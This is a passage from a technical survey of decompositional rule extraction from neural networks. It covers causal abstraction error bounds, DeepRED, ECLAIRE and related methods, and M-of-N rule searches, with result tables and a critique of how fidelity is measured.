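The theory of causal abstraction gives a more general account of when approximate descriptions can be combined. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and recomputes the ones that depend on them. A neural network and a hierarchical explanation of it are both causal models, and a map translates the network's states into values of the explanation's variables. The explanation is an exact abstraction if intervening in the network and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the explanation.

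Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow the routes to give different results. In their basic definition, an explanation is an approximate abstraction with error α if the results differ by at most α for every allowed intervention and input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) instead lets the researcher choose a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic, such as the average distance between the results.

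An example from *Causal Abstraction* shows the difference. The detailed model adds two whole numbers, and the abstract one first rounds them down to multiples of 10. The abstract sum is 10 lower than the rounded-down exact sum whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the worst-case error is 10. Adding four numbers in two layers takes three such additions, and the average error is then 13.5, three times as large. The errors don't cancel because they all have the same sign and addition passes them on in full.

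Beckers and colleagues prove that the order of simplification matters. Abstracting exactly and then approximating the abstract model to within α gives a total error of at most α. If the detailed model is instead approximated to within α before abstracting, the error can grow to kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation stretches the difference between the two detailed models. For a network, this favours choosing the splits first and shortening the rules afterwards. Simplifying the network first might change a unit's value from 0.499 to 0.501. A split at 0.5 would turn that difference of 0.002 into a difference of 1, so k would be at least 500.

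Beckers and colleagues also show that some approximate abstractions can't be made exact by adjusting the abstract model's equations. In their example, X1 determines X2 and X2 determines X3, but the abstract model merges X1 and X3 into one variable. Changing the merged variable affects X2, and changing X2 affects the merged variable. An exact abstract model would therefore need a loop, which their definitions rule out. A chain of layer descriptions would have the same problem if it merged units from layers 1 and 3 into one variable and gave layer 2 a separate one.

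Merging values can also break an abstraction. In a small model from *Causal Abstraction*, X is 0 or 1, Y equals X + 2, and the translation maps both values of X to "True". Y depends on X in the detailed model, but the abstract model can't represent that dependence. The same thing happens when a split groups values that the next layer treats differently, so compression error breaks the abstraction as well as making it less precise.

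Whether the combined error of two steps stays within the sum of their separate errors also depends on how one measures error. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, describe a model of a room whose temperature depends on two air conditioners. They remove the effect of one and then the effect of the other. Under one setting of the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions. The combined error is 1.52, more than twice the sum of 0.61. They also prove that two arbitrarily small errors on this measure can combine into an arbitrarily large one. With their own measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, less than the sum of 0.42.

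These steps are successive simplifications of a whole model, not the layers of a network, but a chain of rules can involve both, for example when someone extracts rules and later shortens them. Méloux and colleagues prove a similar additive bound for average errors over successive simplifications. The bound holds only if the interventions used to score each step match those used for the next, so a researcher who tests the extracted rules on one set of interventions and the shortened rules on another can't simply add the two errors.

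### Passing probabilities upward

A chain of true-or-false variables treats a doubtful literal the same as a nearly certain one. Suppose that, for some input pattern, H is true 60% of the time, and that Y is true 60% of the time when H is true and 10% of the time when H is false. The chain rounds H to true and then Y to true. Keeping the probabilities gives Y a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 chance of being true, so Y is more likely to be false than true.

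Odense describes one way to pass such information upward, using rules with confidence values. The method adds the confidences of the positive literals, subtracts those of the negative ones, and multiplies the result by the rule's confidence. A rule with confidence 40 and two positive literals with confidence 10 each would give 800, so these numbers are scores, not probabilities. Odense expects that researchers would have to try many such schemes to find an effective one.

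In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) turn a trained network into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents. For each layer, they reduce the units' values to a few features with methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They divide each feature's range into intervals that have equal widths, that hold equal numbers of cases, or that meet where cases are rare. The tables record how often a feature falls into each interval, given the intervals that all the features one layer down fall into.

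Berthier and colleagues give an example from a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with two features per layer and two intervals per feature. When the features of one layer have the values 1 and 0, a feature in the layer above has a 5% probability of being 0. A reader can reason upward from input features to labels, or downward from a label to the features that probably produced it. Berthier and colleagues also use the probability tables to flag an input as an outlier if its probability is zero, which means it produces a combination of intervals that never occurred in the training data.

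Berthier and colleagues prove that every input in the data used to build the tables has a probability above zero. This prevents false alarms on those inputs, but it doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. Rischel and Weichwald give a stronger result, that replacing each table in a chain with an approximation produces a total error of at most the sum of the tables' errors, with no stretch factors, because passing two distributions through the same table can't move them further apart. But a table's error is that of its worst row, no matter how rarely that row occurs, so for yes-or-no rules a single wrong row gives the maximum error of 1.

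The result also doesn't cover the step from the network to the tables. Suppose a unit has the value 0.6 when x is false and 0.9 when x is true, and the next layer fires when that value is above 0.75, so the output always equals x. If both values fall into the same interval and x is true half the time, the correct table for the output gives a probability of 50%. Every table is exactly right, but the chain of tables predicts 50% whatever x is, because the interval removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 that the next layer uses.

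Adding features and intervals would preserve more of this detail, but the tables would grow quickly. With ten features in the layer below and five intervals for each, each table would have 5^10 rows, or nearly ten million. The 60,000 training images of MNIST, the digit dataset that Berthier and colleagues use, could fill at most 0.6% of those rows.

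## Experiments that extract rules from every layer and merge them

A decision tree usually has far fewer branches than a full probability table has rows, because it splits only on units that help to predict its target. Most experiments on whole chains of rules have therefore used decision trees to describe each layer. Most also finish by substituting the rules into one another until they refer only to the network's inputs, which has caused much of their problems.

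### From CRED to DeepRED

Sato and Tsukimoto's CRED, published in 2001, works on networks with one hidden layer. It runs the training cases through the network, records the value of every hidden unit, and passes these values to the decision-tree program C4.5, the forerunner of C5.0. The resulting tree predicts the class from splits on hidden units. In an example that Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, take from the original work, the tree yields one rule for class 1:

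- class 1 if h2 is above 0.5 and h1 is at or below 0.6

CRED then explains the two literals in this rule. It labels each training case by whether h2 is above 0.5 and grows a second tree, which predicts the label from the inputs. This tree gives three rules. The literal for h2 holds if input i0 is above 0.5, if i0 is at or below 0.5 and i1 has the value a, or if i0 is at or below 0.5 and i1 has the value b. CRED grows a third tree for h1 in the same way. It then substitutes the rules from both trees for the literals, which removes the hidden units from the explanation.

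DeepRED extends this procedure to any number of hidden layers. For each class, it grows a tree over the last hidden layer. It then grows a new tree over the layer below to predict each distinct split in that tree, and repeats this down to the inputs. It needs only one tree for a split that occurs in several rules, and it drops any unit that occurs in no tree.

DeepRED then merges the rules from the top down. It replaces the literals about the last hidden layer with rules about the layer below, deletes rules that can never fire (such as "i1 is below 0.1 and above 0.2"), removes redundant literals, and repeats the process one layer down.

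Each tree learns from the network's true values, so C4.5 keeps the local errors low, but nothing in the procedure corrects the end-to-end error. Zilke explains why some local errors may still be large in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, the master's thesis behind the method. A single unit can test whether i1 is at least as large as i2, but C4.5 compares one variable at a time with a fixed threshold. It therefore has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits, and in the worst case it needs one for every training case.

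### Five networks and a flat baseline

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks, all with at least 97% accuracy on their test cases. Two of the tasks use real data and three are artificial.

| Network | Task | Inputs | Units in hidden layers | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one handwritten digit or another | 784 | 10, 5 | 4 of 21 |
| letter | one letter or another | 16 | 40, 30 | 26 of 36 |
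| artif-I | rules that compare inputs with each other | 5 | 10, 5 | 11 of 36 |
| artif-II | rules that suit a decision tree better | 5 | 10, 5 | 23 of 36 |
| XOR | parity of eight bits | 8 | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 of 12 |

The runs differed in their C4.5 settings, the share of the training data used, and the amount of input pruning, a preliminary step that removes unnecessary inputs. The baseline was C4.5 alone, trained on the inputs and the network's outputs, which makes it a flat, pedagogical method.

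About 46% of the DeepRED runs failed. Eleven exceeded the 24-hour limit, and 54 needed more than the ten gigabytes of memory available. Zilke traced all 54 memory failures to merging the layers' rules into a flat explanation. By then, DeepRED had already described each layer in terms of the one below, so each of those runs had produced a complete hierarchical explanation.

When DeepRED did finish, it beat the baseline on two of the five networks. On one of them, artif-I, it produced four rules with 12 literals in total and a fidelity of about 93%. A comparable baseline run needed 35 rules and 265 literals for about 92%. However, input pruning had removed two of the five inputs before DeepRED started, and the baseline ran without pruning, so part of the difference in length may come from the pruning rather than from using the hidden layers. The four rules also omit one of the three conditions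 that define the task, because that condition needs the two missing inputs.

On artif-II the baseline was clearly better. On MNIST it reached a fidelity of about 94% with eight literals, while DeepRED needed 120,426 literals to reach the same fidelity. In another MNIST run, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules and then hit the time limit before it finished calculating their fidelity.

The other success was the XOR network. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on all 256, whereas C4.5 alone never did better than chance. The network is a tree of two-bit XORs. To describe the first pair, DeepRED needs training cases with all four combinations of bits 1 and 2, but the other bits can have any values. For a four-bit version, the cases 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough, whereas a flat learner needs all sixteen. Those four cases contain every combination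 of the first pair, of the second pair, and of the two intermediate XORs.

Zilke and colleagues present this as evidence of the benefit of looking inside a network. It is for this network, but they had set the weights by hand and included only the connections that the XORs required. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) tried DeepRED on fully connected networks with the same layers, trained in the ordinary way. They did not get the same result, even when the networks were trained on all 256 inputs. Most of the logic ended up in the rules between the inputs and the first hidden layer, each of those rules used most of the inputs, and accuracy on unseen cases never rose above 50%. DeepRED can recover a clean hierarchy when the network contains one, but ordinary training did not produce one in these experiments.

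### Why merged rules multiply

Suppose a rule requires three literals about hidden units to hold, and the layer below has four rules for each literal. The merged version needs a separate rule for every combination, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules.

Merging another layer increases the number of rules much further. If every rule in the lower layers also has three literals, each of the 64 merged rules has nine. Replacing each of these nine literals with four rules turns one merged rule into 4^9 = 262,144, and the whole set into 16,777,216 rules of up to 27 literals. Before merging, the explanation has one rule at the top, 12 in the middle and 144 at the bottom, or 157 in all.

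DeepRED deletes merged rules that contradict themselves, but this doesn't always shorten the list. In the eight-bit XOR network, the top XOR has 2 rules. Substituting the rules for the XORs below it gives 8, and substituting the rules for the bottom XORs gives the full flat list of 128, which can't be shortened. Merging therefore loses the compact structure that DeepRED had found inside the network.

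*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for medical data and applies it to breast cancer. Part of that system, REM-D, works on the same principle but takes less time and memory. It uses the faster C5.0 and substitutes each set of rules as soon as it has extracted them, so it holds fewer intermediate rules at once. It still has to combine every rule for one literal with every rule for the next, and its running time is still exponential in the worst case.

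### ECLAIRE: two steps at any depth

ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, avoids chaining altogether. It treats each hidden layer separately and connects it directly to the output and the inputs:

1. For one hidden layer, C5.0 finds rules that predict the network's answer from the units in that layer. One of them might be "class 1 if unit 4 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is at or below 0.5".
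2. ECLAIRE labels each training case by whether the whole body of that rule holds, and runs C5.0 again to predict this label from the inputs. Every rule it finds for "holds" becomes a rule for class 1.
3. ECLAIRE repeats this for the other rules and the other layers and pools the results. For a new case, the pooled rules vote.

ECLAIRE produces fewer rules than DeepRED because it treats the whole body of a rule as a single target. DeepRED would grow separate trees for units 4 and 7, and if these gave N1 and N2 rules, it would have to combine them into N1 × N2 rules. ECLAIRE grows one tree for both conditions together. It adds rule counts only across separate rules, so two rules whose bodies need N1 and N2 input rules produce N1 + N2 in total. With C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and at most with the cube of the number of training cases.

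Errors also have less opportunity to accumulate. A chain through a network with five hidden layers requires six fitted descriptions in a row, but each ECLAIRE rule depends on only two, regardless of the network's depth. The drawback is that ECLAIRE never describes one hidden layer in terms of another.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared four methods on six tasks. PedC5.0 is the flat baseline, which runs C5.0 on the inputs and the network's answers. DeepRED\* is DeepRED with C5.0 in place of C4.5. The XOR task here has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the class is the XOR of the first two after rounding. MB-ER and MB-HIST are the breast cancer tasks, MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and Letters has 26 classes, one for each letter. Each cell gives the average fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

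| Task | Hidden layers | PedC5.0 (flat) | DeepRED\* | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3 | 53% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) |
| MB-ER | 2 | 93% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
| MB-HIST | 2 | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) |
| MAGIC | 3 | 85.4% (58) | 81% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
| MiniBooNE | 5 | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
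| Letters | 2 | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

The hidden layers make a large difference only on XOR. Neither of the two relevant inputs reveals anything about the class by itself, so C5.0 finds no useful first split and gives the same answer for every case. The network's hidden units combine the inputs, so splits on those units do reveal the class.

On the five other tasks, the nested methods, DeepRED\* and REM-D, match the flat baseline at best. ECLAIRE does better than the baseline on three of them, but by no more than 2 percentage points, and it always needs more rules. On MiniBooNE it gains half a percentage point with nearly ten times as many rules. On Letters it does worse than the baseline.

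Another experiment on Letters suggests that the choice of tree program can matter more than access to hidden layers. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, another standard program, the flat baseline rose from 60.3% to 85.2% and ECLAIRE from 55.7% to 85.3%. The flat baseline had 1,094 rules and ECLAIRE had 3,706.

### Nested errors or heavy pruning?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues predicted that the nested methods would do worse because they stack one approximation on another. The results fit that prediction but don't isolate the cause, because DeepRED\* and REM-D often needed much cruder trees than the other methods to finish within six hours.

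The crucial setting is the smallest group of cases that C5.0 may split. On MiniBooNE, it was 15 cases for the flat baseline, about 100 for ECLAIRE, and about 3,900 for DeepRED\*. On Letters, DeepRED\* and REM-D could not split groups smaller than 30% of the dataset, or 6,000 cases. An average letter has only about 770 cases, so these trees had little chance of isolating a single letter. A fidelity of 4% is no better than random guessing among 26 letters, and trees this crude might have scored that low even on a network with a single hidden layer.

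The fairest comparison in the table is on MB-ER, where DeepRED\*, REM-D and ECLAIRE all used a minimum of five cases. The nested methods scored 92.3% and ECLAIRE scored 94.7%. The gap is consistent with some accumulation of error, but it is about as large as the standard deviation of the nested methods' scores across the five test rounds, and the network has only two hidden layers.

The need for pruning is a drawback of merging, so the table is good evidence against DeepRED\* and REM-D as practical tools, but much weaker evidence that chains of rules are inaccurate. An experiment could measure the accuracy of these chains by leaving the rules unmerged and running them layer by layer on the test cases. This would avoid the explosion, allow finer trees, and show each layer's local error next to the end-to-end error.

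The number of rules from the nested methods also varied widely. On XOR, DeepRED\* produced an average of 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of about 16,000, while ECLAIRE averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Shams and colleagues had suggested that some trained networks have less interpretable hidden layers than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame the method instead. Decision trees can change a great deal when the training cases change slightly, and substitution multiplies the differences. ECLAIRE's steadier results on the same tasks support their explanation.

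### Changing the network before extraction

Ordinary training may hide the structure that DeepRED needs, so González and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the network. The first removes connections one at a time, retrains after each removal, and restores a connection if accuracy falls too far. The second adds a penalty that pushes each hidden unit's value towards one end or the other of its range, so that converting the value to true or false loses less information.

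The researchers used twenty Boolean functions, so they knew exactly what each network computed. One was "(x1 and x3 and x5) or (x2 and not x0 and not x3 and not x4 and not x5)". In the rules DeepRED extracted from the original network, some hidden literals needed four or five conjunctions of inputs each. After both kinds of retraining, every literal in the first hidden layer had a single rule with one or two inputs, such as "x1 and x3".

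The retrained networks also gave better rules for unseen cases. With a quarter of the possible inputs available, DeepRED on the retrained networks, which had fewer connections, beat flat C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions. On networks without retraining, it showed no significant advantage over C4.5. No version solved the parity function, which had originally motivated the work, and accuracy on it was at or below 50%.

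The two kinds of retraining partly conflict. Removing connections concentrates the logic in fewer units, which then take on several meaningful levels instead of two. When González and colleagues allowed only one split per unit, at the middle of its range, accuracy dropped sharply for networks that had been retrained to remove connections but not to push units to their extremes. Retraining for both prevented the drop but left more connections in place.

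DEXiRE, a method from 2022, makes a copy of the network whose hidden units have nearly binary outputs, trains the copy further to restore its accuracy, and finds the pattern of unit values most typical of each class. It then writes Boolean rules for each hidden layer and merges them. Its rules were often about as faithful as ECLAIRE's, though not on images of handwritten digits.

Both approaches change what the rules explain. A retrained network may give the same answers as the original but compute them differently, so its rules are evidence about the original's outputs but not its hidden layers. This matters less to a developer who can deploy the retrained network instead.

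### Successors in 2025 and 2026

To limit this explosion, one of the two most recent methods uses a single hidden layer, and the other keeps all the layers but never merges their rules.

*NEUROLOGIC* uses the first approach. For each class, it ranks the units in the chosen layer by how well a single threshold separates that class from the others, and keeps the best few. A threshold's score is the share of the class at or above it plus the share of the other classes below it, so a perfect unit scores 2 and a useless one scores 1. A decision tree then combines the selected threshold tests, called literals, into rules, and a separate step relates each literal to the inputs.

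On MAGIC, *NEUROLOGIC* reports 90.8% fidelity with 6 rules, compared with 87.4% for ECLAIRE with about 390 rules. On XOR, ECLAIRE has slightly higher fidelity (91.4% compared with 90.3%) but uses 87 rules, while *NEUROLOGIC* uses 11.

The comparison of rule lengths is misleading, however. It lists an average of 263 literals per rule for ECLAIRE on XOR and 6.8 for *NEUROLOGIC*. ECLAIRE's own results list 87 rules with about 3 literals each, so 263 is the total, not the average. *NEUROLOGIC*'s average multiplied by its number of rules gives a total of about 73, so ECLAIRE's explanation is still between three and four times as long.

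*NEUROLOGIC* also works on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, because it skips the layer-by-layer chain. The test used a small six-layer model that sorts tweets into four emotions. To relate a hidden literal to the text, the method masks a keyword and checks whether the literal changes from true to false. Such a change is stronger evidence than a correlation between the word and the unit, since it shows that the word affects the unit in that sentence.

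Trieu and Son take the second approach. Their method grows trees downward much as DeepRED does, but it keeps the rules in layers, as a logic program that a solver can run. They say the program's length grows in proportion to the network's size. On the ten-input XOR task, their method's rules were more accurate than those of ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED for all five networks they report. In one set of tests, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% depending on how the data was split, while their method's accuracy varied much less.

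These networks had only one hidden layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about long chains. The gap in accuracy between the rules and the network was larger in a harder version, in which the class is the XOR of three inputs. The best rules were right 83.4% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the network they came from.

Because the rules keep the hidden units, Trieu and Son could score each unit by multiplying the number of times it occurs in rule heads by the number of times it occurs in rule bodies. A few units accounted for most of the total, so they trained a new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128. Its accuracy was 92.1%, no worse than before. The result fits their reading of the rules but doesn't confirm it, because a network with 16 units had already reached 90.8% without this guidance. Removing the low-scoring units from the original network would have been a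 more direct test.

### What a high fidelity leaves open

Fidelity compares the rules' final answers with the network's, so it can't show that the rules follow the network's own reasoning. DeepRED's merged rules for the XOR network have perfect fidelity, but they would be the same for a network that computes parity by counting the bits.

When fidelity is imperfect, rules can also include conditions that play little or no part in the network. On the ten-input XOR task, many of the rules from DeepRED\* and REM-D depend on the eight irrelevant inputs, while ECLAIRE's rules rarely do. These irrelevant conditions probably come from the extraction rather than the network, since the network is right about 97% of the time. Yet the three methods' fidelity scores differ by only about 3 points.

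A high score can even be easy to get. On MB-HIST, all four methods have a fidelity of just over 89%. But 91.3% of the patients in that dataset have the same type of tumour, so a rule that always names that type would be right more often than any of the four sets of rules.

Decompositional methods derive their rules from the network's hidden units, so before merging, the rules arguably describe its reasoning better than a tree fitted to inputs and outputs does. Each of these rules describes a particular unit, and a researcher can test that description directly. Merging removes the descriptions of individual units. The comparisons of DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE score only the merged rules, so they don't test the unmerged ones, which are the most informative part of the extraction.

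### Whether merged rules are still hierarchical

A merged rule set is a flat explanation by the definition used so far, because it contains no hidden variables. DeepRED extracted the rules hierarchically, which helped it find rules for the XOR network that a flat learner could not. But a reader who sees only the 128 merged rules can't tell how DeepRED found them.

ECLAIRE's rules are also flat, and it hardly uses the hidden layers as a hierarchy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare the layers to the samples of data in a random forest, a method that improves predictions by combining many trees. Each layer is another version of the same training data, and combining several versions reduces the effect of accidents in any one. On MiniBooNE, using only every third hidden layer halved the running time and the number of rules with very little loss of fidelity. Skipping layers is convenient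 for prediction, but an account of the steps in a computation could not so easily leave out two of every three layers.

Merging still suits an auditor who only wants to know which cases a network accepts. A literal such as "unit 6 in layer 2 is above 0.32" doesn't help the auditor unless someone has worked out what the unit represents.

Zilke noticed that DeepRED collects the information for a layered explanation and then discards it, and suggested using brackets in the final rules to show which parts came from which hidden unit. The thesis leaves this for later work because brackets would prevent some of the deletions that keep merged rules short, and because deeper networks would still be hard to follow. The first reason applies only to rules that are already multiplied out. A layered program like Trieu and Son's names each hidden literal once and refers back to it, so it keeps the grouping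 without multiplying out the rules. It can also supply a merged rule on request for a single case. The solver finds the rules that fired, and substituting along that path gives one conjunction of inputs instead of millions.

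## Experiments that test one layer at a time

Other researchers have scored the rules for individual hidden units one layer at a time, before any merging. Their experiments show which layers have short, accurate descriptions, but few also run the descriptions as a chain.

### Rules with confidence values

In *Deep Logic Networks*, Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018) extract rules from deep belief networks, which are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. It learns without labels which patterns are common in the data. Its units are on or off, and a hidden unit is more likely to be on than off when the weighted sum of the visible units plus the hidden unit's bias is positive. Each machine after the first uses the hidden units of the one below as its data.

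The method writes one rule for each hidden unit, with a number called its confidence. The rule is a conjunction of literals about the layer below, and it works in both directions: the unit should be on if the conjunction holds and off if it doesn't. Inputs with negative weights become negated literals. To choose the literals and the confidence c, the method replaces every weight with c, −c or 0 and makes the squared differences as small as it can. It starts with all the inputs in the rule and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

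1. Set c to the average size of the weights still in the rule, ignoring their signs.
2. Drop every literal whose weight is no larger than half of c.

Odense works through a unit with weights of 2, −1 and −0.5 on x1, x2 and x3. The average absolute weight is 3.5/3, or about 1.17. The procedure drops x3 because 0.5 is less than half of that average, which is about 0.58. The remaining two weights have an average absolute value of 3/2, and both are larger than half of it in absolute value, so the procedure stops. The rule is "x1 and not x2", with a confidence of 3/2. Dropping x3 reduces the sum of the squared differences from 1.17 to 0.75.

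In one of Tran and d'Avila Garcez's examples, a machine with ten hidden units learns the four rows of the XOR truth table, with the answer as a third visible unit. Nine of the ten extracted rules each describe one of the four rows, with confidences between 1.3 and 7.4. The tenth describes a row that never occurs, but its confidence is only 0.16, so in this example confidence is a good guide to which rules to trust.

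### High confidence with low accuracy

Odense proves that a rule's confidence is not, in general, a good guide to its accuracy. Suppose a hidden unit has ten inputs, all with a weight of 100, and no bias. The extracted rule is the conjunction of all ten inputs, with a confidence of 100. But the unit is almost certain to be on whenever at least one input is on. The rule is therefore right when every input is on, right half the time when every input is off, and almost always wrong on the other 1,022 input patterns. If all 1,024 patterns are equally likely, its accuracy is about 0.15%. Adding inputs brings the accuracy arbitrarily close to zero, and increasing the weights raises the confidence without limit.

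Confidence reflects how well the rule fits the weights, and in this case the fit is perfect. The mistake is to join the literals with "and". The rule 1-of-10, with the same literals, would be right 99.95% of the time. Odense therefore keeps the literals but turns each conjunction into an M-of-N rule, choosing the smallest M for which M times the confidence outweighs all the negative weights together. In the earlier example, the negative weights add up to −1.5 and the confidence is 3/2, so M is 1 and the rule becomes 1-of-{x1, not x2}. (A later page of the thesis misprints the confidence as 3/4. With that value M would be 2, and the rule would still be a conjunction.)

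The new rule is better but not the best available. In the example, the unit is more likely than not to match x1, except when all three inputs are off, when it is equally likely to be on or off. Excluding that pattern, the conjunction is wrong on two patterns, the 1-of-2 rule on one, and "x1" alone on none.

On twelve small machines that had learned logical functions, average errors were 17% to 36% for the conjunctions and 10% to 16% for the M-of-N rules. Some of this error is unavoidable because deterministic rules can't perfectly predict units that turn on and off partly at random.

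### Searching for an accurate short rule

When a quick method like this finds a poor rule, the fault may lie with the method, or the unit may have no good short rule. Odense and d'Avila Garcez wanted to separate these two cases, so they designed a slower and more thorough search. For each hidden unit, it works as follows:

1. Choose splits for the unit and its inputs in the way described earlier, using information gain (the reduction in uncertainty) as the measure.
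2. Order the inputs by the size of their weights, and negate the literals of those with negative weights.
3. Take the first N literals, for every possible N, and try every M from 1 to N. Also try "always true" and "always false".
4. Keep the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity, where complexity is the score from 0 to 1 described earlier and β sets the price of a longer rule.

The ordering makes the search practical by leaving only 8,256 candidate rules for a unit with 128 inputs, plus the two constant ones, instead of more than 10^38 sets of literals. Odense proves that the search always finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are true or false and every combination is equally common. In trained networks, however, the inputs are often correlated, so an input with a large weight may add little to a rule that already includes a near copy of it.

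One of Odense's examples is a unit in the first layer of a convolutional network that classifies small pictures of clothes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The lower layers of a convolutional network apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. This unit receives a patch of 25 pixels. As β rises, the search returns shorter rules. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the values of β at which each rule is the best of the four.

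| Rule | Error | Complexity | Best when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 6.1% | 0.227 | below 0.18 |
| 2-of-4 | 7.7% | 0.138 | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| 2-of-3 | 10.0% | 0.099 | 0.59 to 2.3 |
| 1-of-1 | 33.0% | 0 | above 2.3 |

The constant rules also have a complexity of 0, so they must be wrong at least 33% of the time, or the search would have returned one of them instead of the 1-of-1 rule. An error of 6.1% is therefore good for a rule that ignores 19 of the 25 pixels. But the unit has little to do with the network's answer. Although it is at the filter's most informative position in the image, knowing whether it is above its split reduces the uncertainty about the predicted class by only 0.05 bits, while identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits.

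### Results for three digit classifiers

Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied the search to three networks that recognise MNIST digits. Each has two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 filters, a third layer of 128 units, and a final layer with one unit per digit. One network uses ReLUs in its convolutional layers and another uses tanh units, and both learned all their layers from labelled digits. The third is an autoencoder whose lower three layers first learned to reconstruct images without labels. Only the final layer was then trained to classify the digits.

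The ReLU and tanh networks had about the same minimum error in each layer, but the rules for the tanh network's first three layers could be much shorter before the error rose noticeably. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that this is because tanh levels off for large values, which may leave fewer inputs that matter only slightly.

In both networks, the third layer was the hardest to describe, and allowing longer rules did not solve the problem. Many inputs to a unit in this layer seemed too weak individually to include in a rule, although together they had a significant effect on the unit. Only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate.

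The autoencoder gave almost the opposite result. Its third layer was easier to describe than in the other networks, but its final layer had no accurate rules of any length. The rules for its second layer had an error of 6.1% at a complexity of 0.144, slightly better than the tanh network's 6.6% at 0.18.

To find out how much a better search might help, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their M-of-N search with CORELS, which finds provably optimal rule lists for a given complexity penalty. In the first layer of a small network that rates cars, CORELS reached 93.4% accuracy at a complexity of 0.124, and the M-of-N search reached 90.3% at 0.131. In the second layer, CORELS reached 99.05% at 0.053, and the M-of-N search reached 98.4% at 0.057.

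In the first layer, the M-of-N rules make nearly 50% more errors than the optimal ones (9.7% against 6.6%), although the researchers call these differences marginal. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units, so the digit networks could not be checked this way. The third layer may have better rules that the search missed.

### How simple the final layer is

Odense extended the final-layer test to six datasets. Each accuracy in the table is the average share of cases in which a rule matches its output unit, with the average complexity in brackets. The last column, calculated from the complexity formula, gives an M-of-N rule with about the same score as the average at β = 0.1.

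| Dataset | Inputs to final layer | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | Comparable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti (faces) | 256 | 100% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.024) | 3-of-6 |
| MNIST | 128 | 99.6% (0.7) | 98.7% (0.06) | 3-of-9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 99.3% (0.28) | 98.8% (0.06) | 30-of-60 |
| Car ratings | 8 | 99.9% (0.18) | 99.7% (0.0) | 1-of-1 |
| DNA promoters | 25 | 99.1% (0.9) | 96.4% (0.06) | 1-of-3 |
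| E. coli proteins | 100 | 96.8% (0.145) | 96.5% (0.06) | 3-of-6 |

The paper's text gives the final-layer error on MNIST as 0.013%, but the 98.7% in its table means an error of 1.3%. The percent sign in the text is probably a mistake, since 1.3% is 0.013 as a fraction.

A small penalty on complexity makes the rules much shorter and lowers accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on five of the six datasets. But complexity scores are hard to compare between layers of different widths, and here they make Fashion-MNIST look simpler than it is. A score of 0.06 corresponds to a manageable rule when there are 128 inputs, but to something like a 30-of-60 rule when there are 1,024.

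The accuracies also need a baseline, such as a constant rule that always gives the same answer. An output unit for one of ten equally common digits should be on in about 10% of cases, so "always false" would be right 90% of the time. For one of the 40 people in the Olivetti photographs, it would be right 97.5% of the time. Hidden units can be much more evenly divided between on and off. For the clothing unit, a constant rule was wrong at least 33% of the time. The 3-of-6 rule for that unit has an error of 6.1%, which removes more than 80% of the constant rule's errors. The final-layer rules for the same dataset have an error of 1.2%, which removes about 88%. By this measure, the final layer's advantage in accuracy is much smaller than the raw errors suggest.

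### True inputs at every layer

In all these tests, Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each layer's rules the network's true values from the layer below. This is the right design for comparing layers, because a poor description low in the network can't affect the results higher up. But it also means that each figure covers the error from one layer only, so the experiments don't measure how errors accumulate across layers.

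Odense decided against building the chain, assuming that its accuracy would be "bottlenecked" by the least accurate layer. The majority vote described earlier is a counterexample, because its output was almost never wrong even though its hidden layer often contained at least one error. The chain's accuracy therefore has to be measured by running it.

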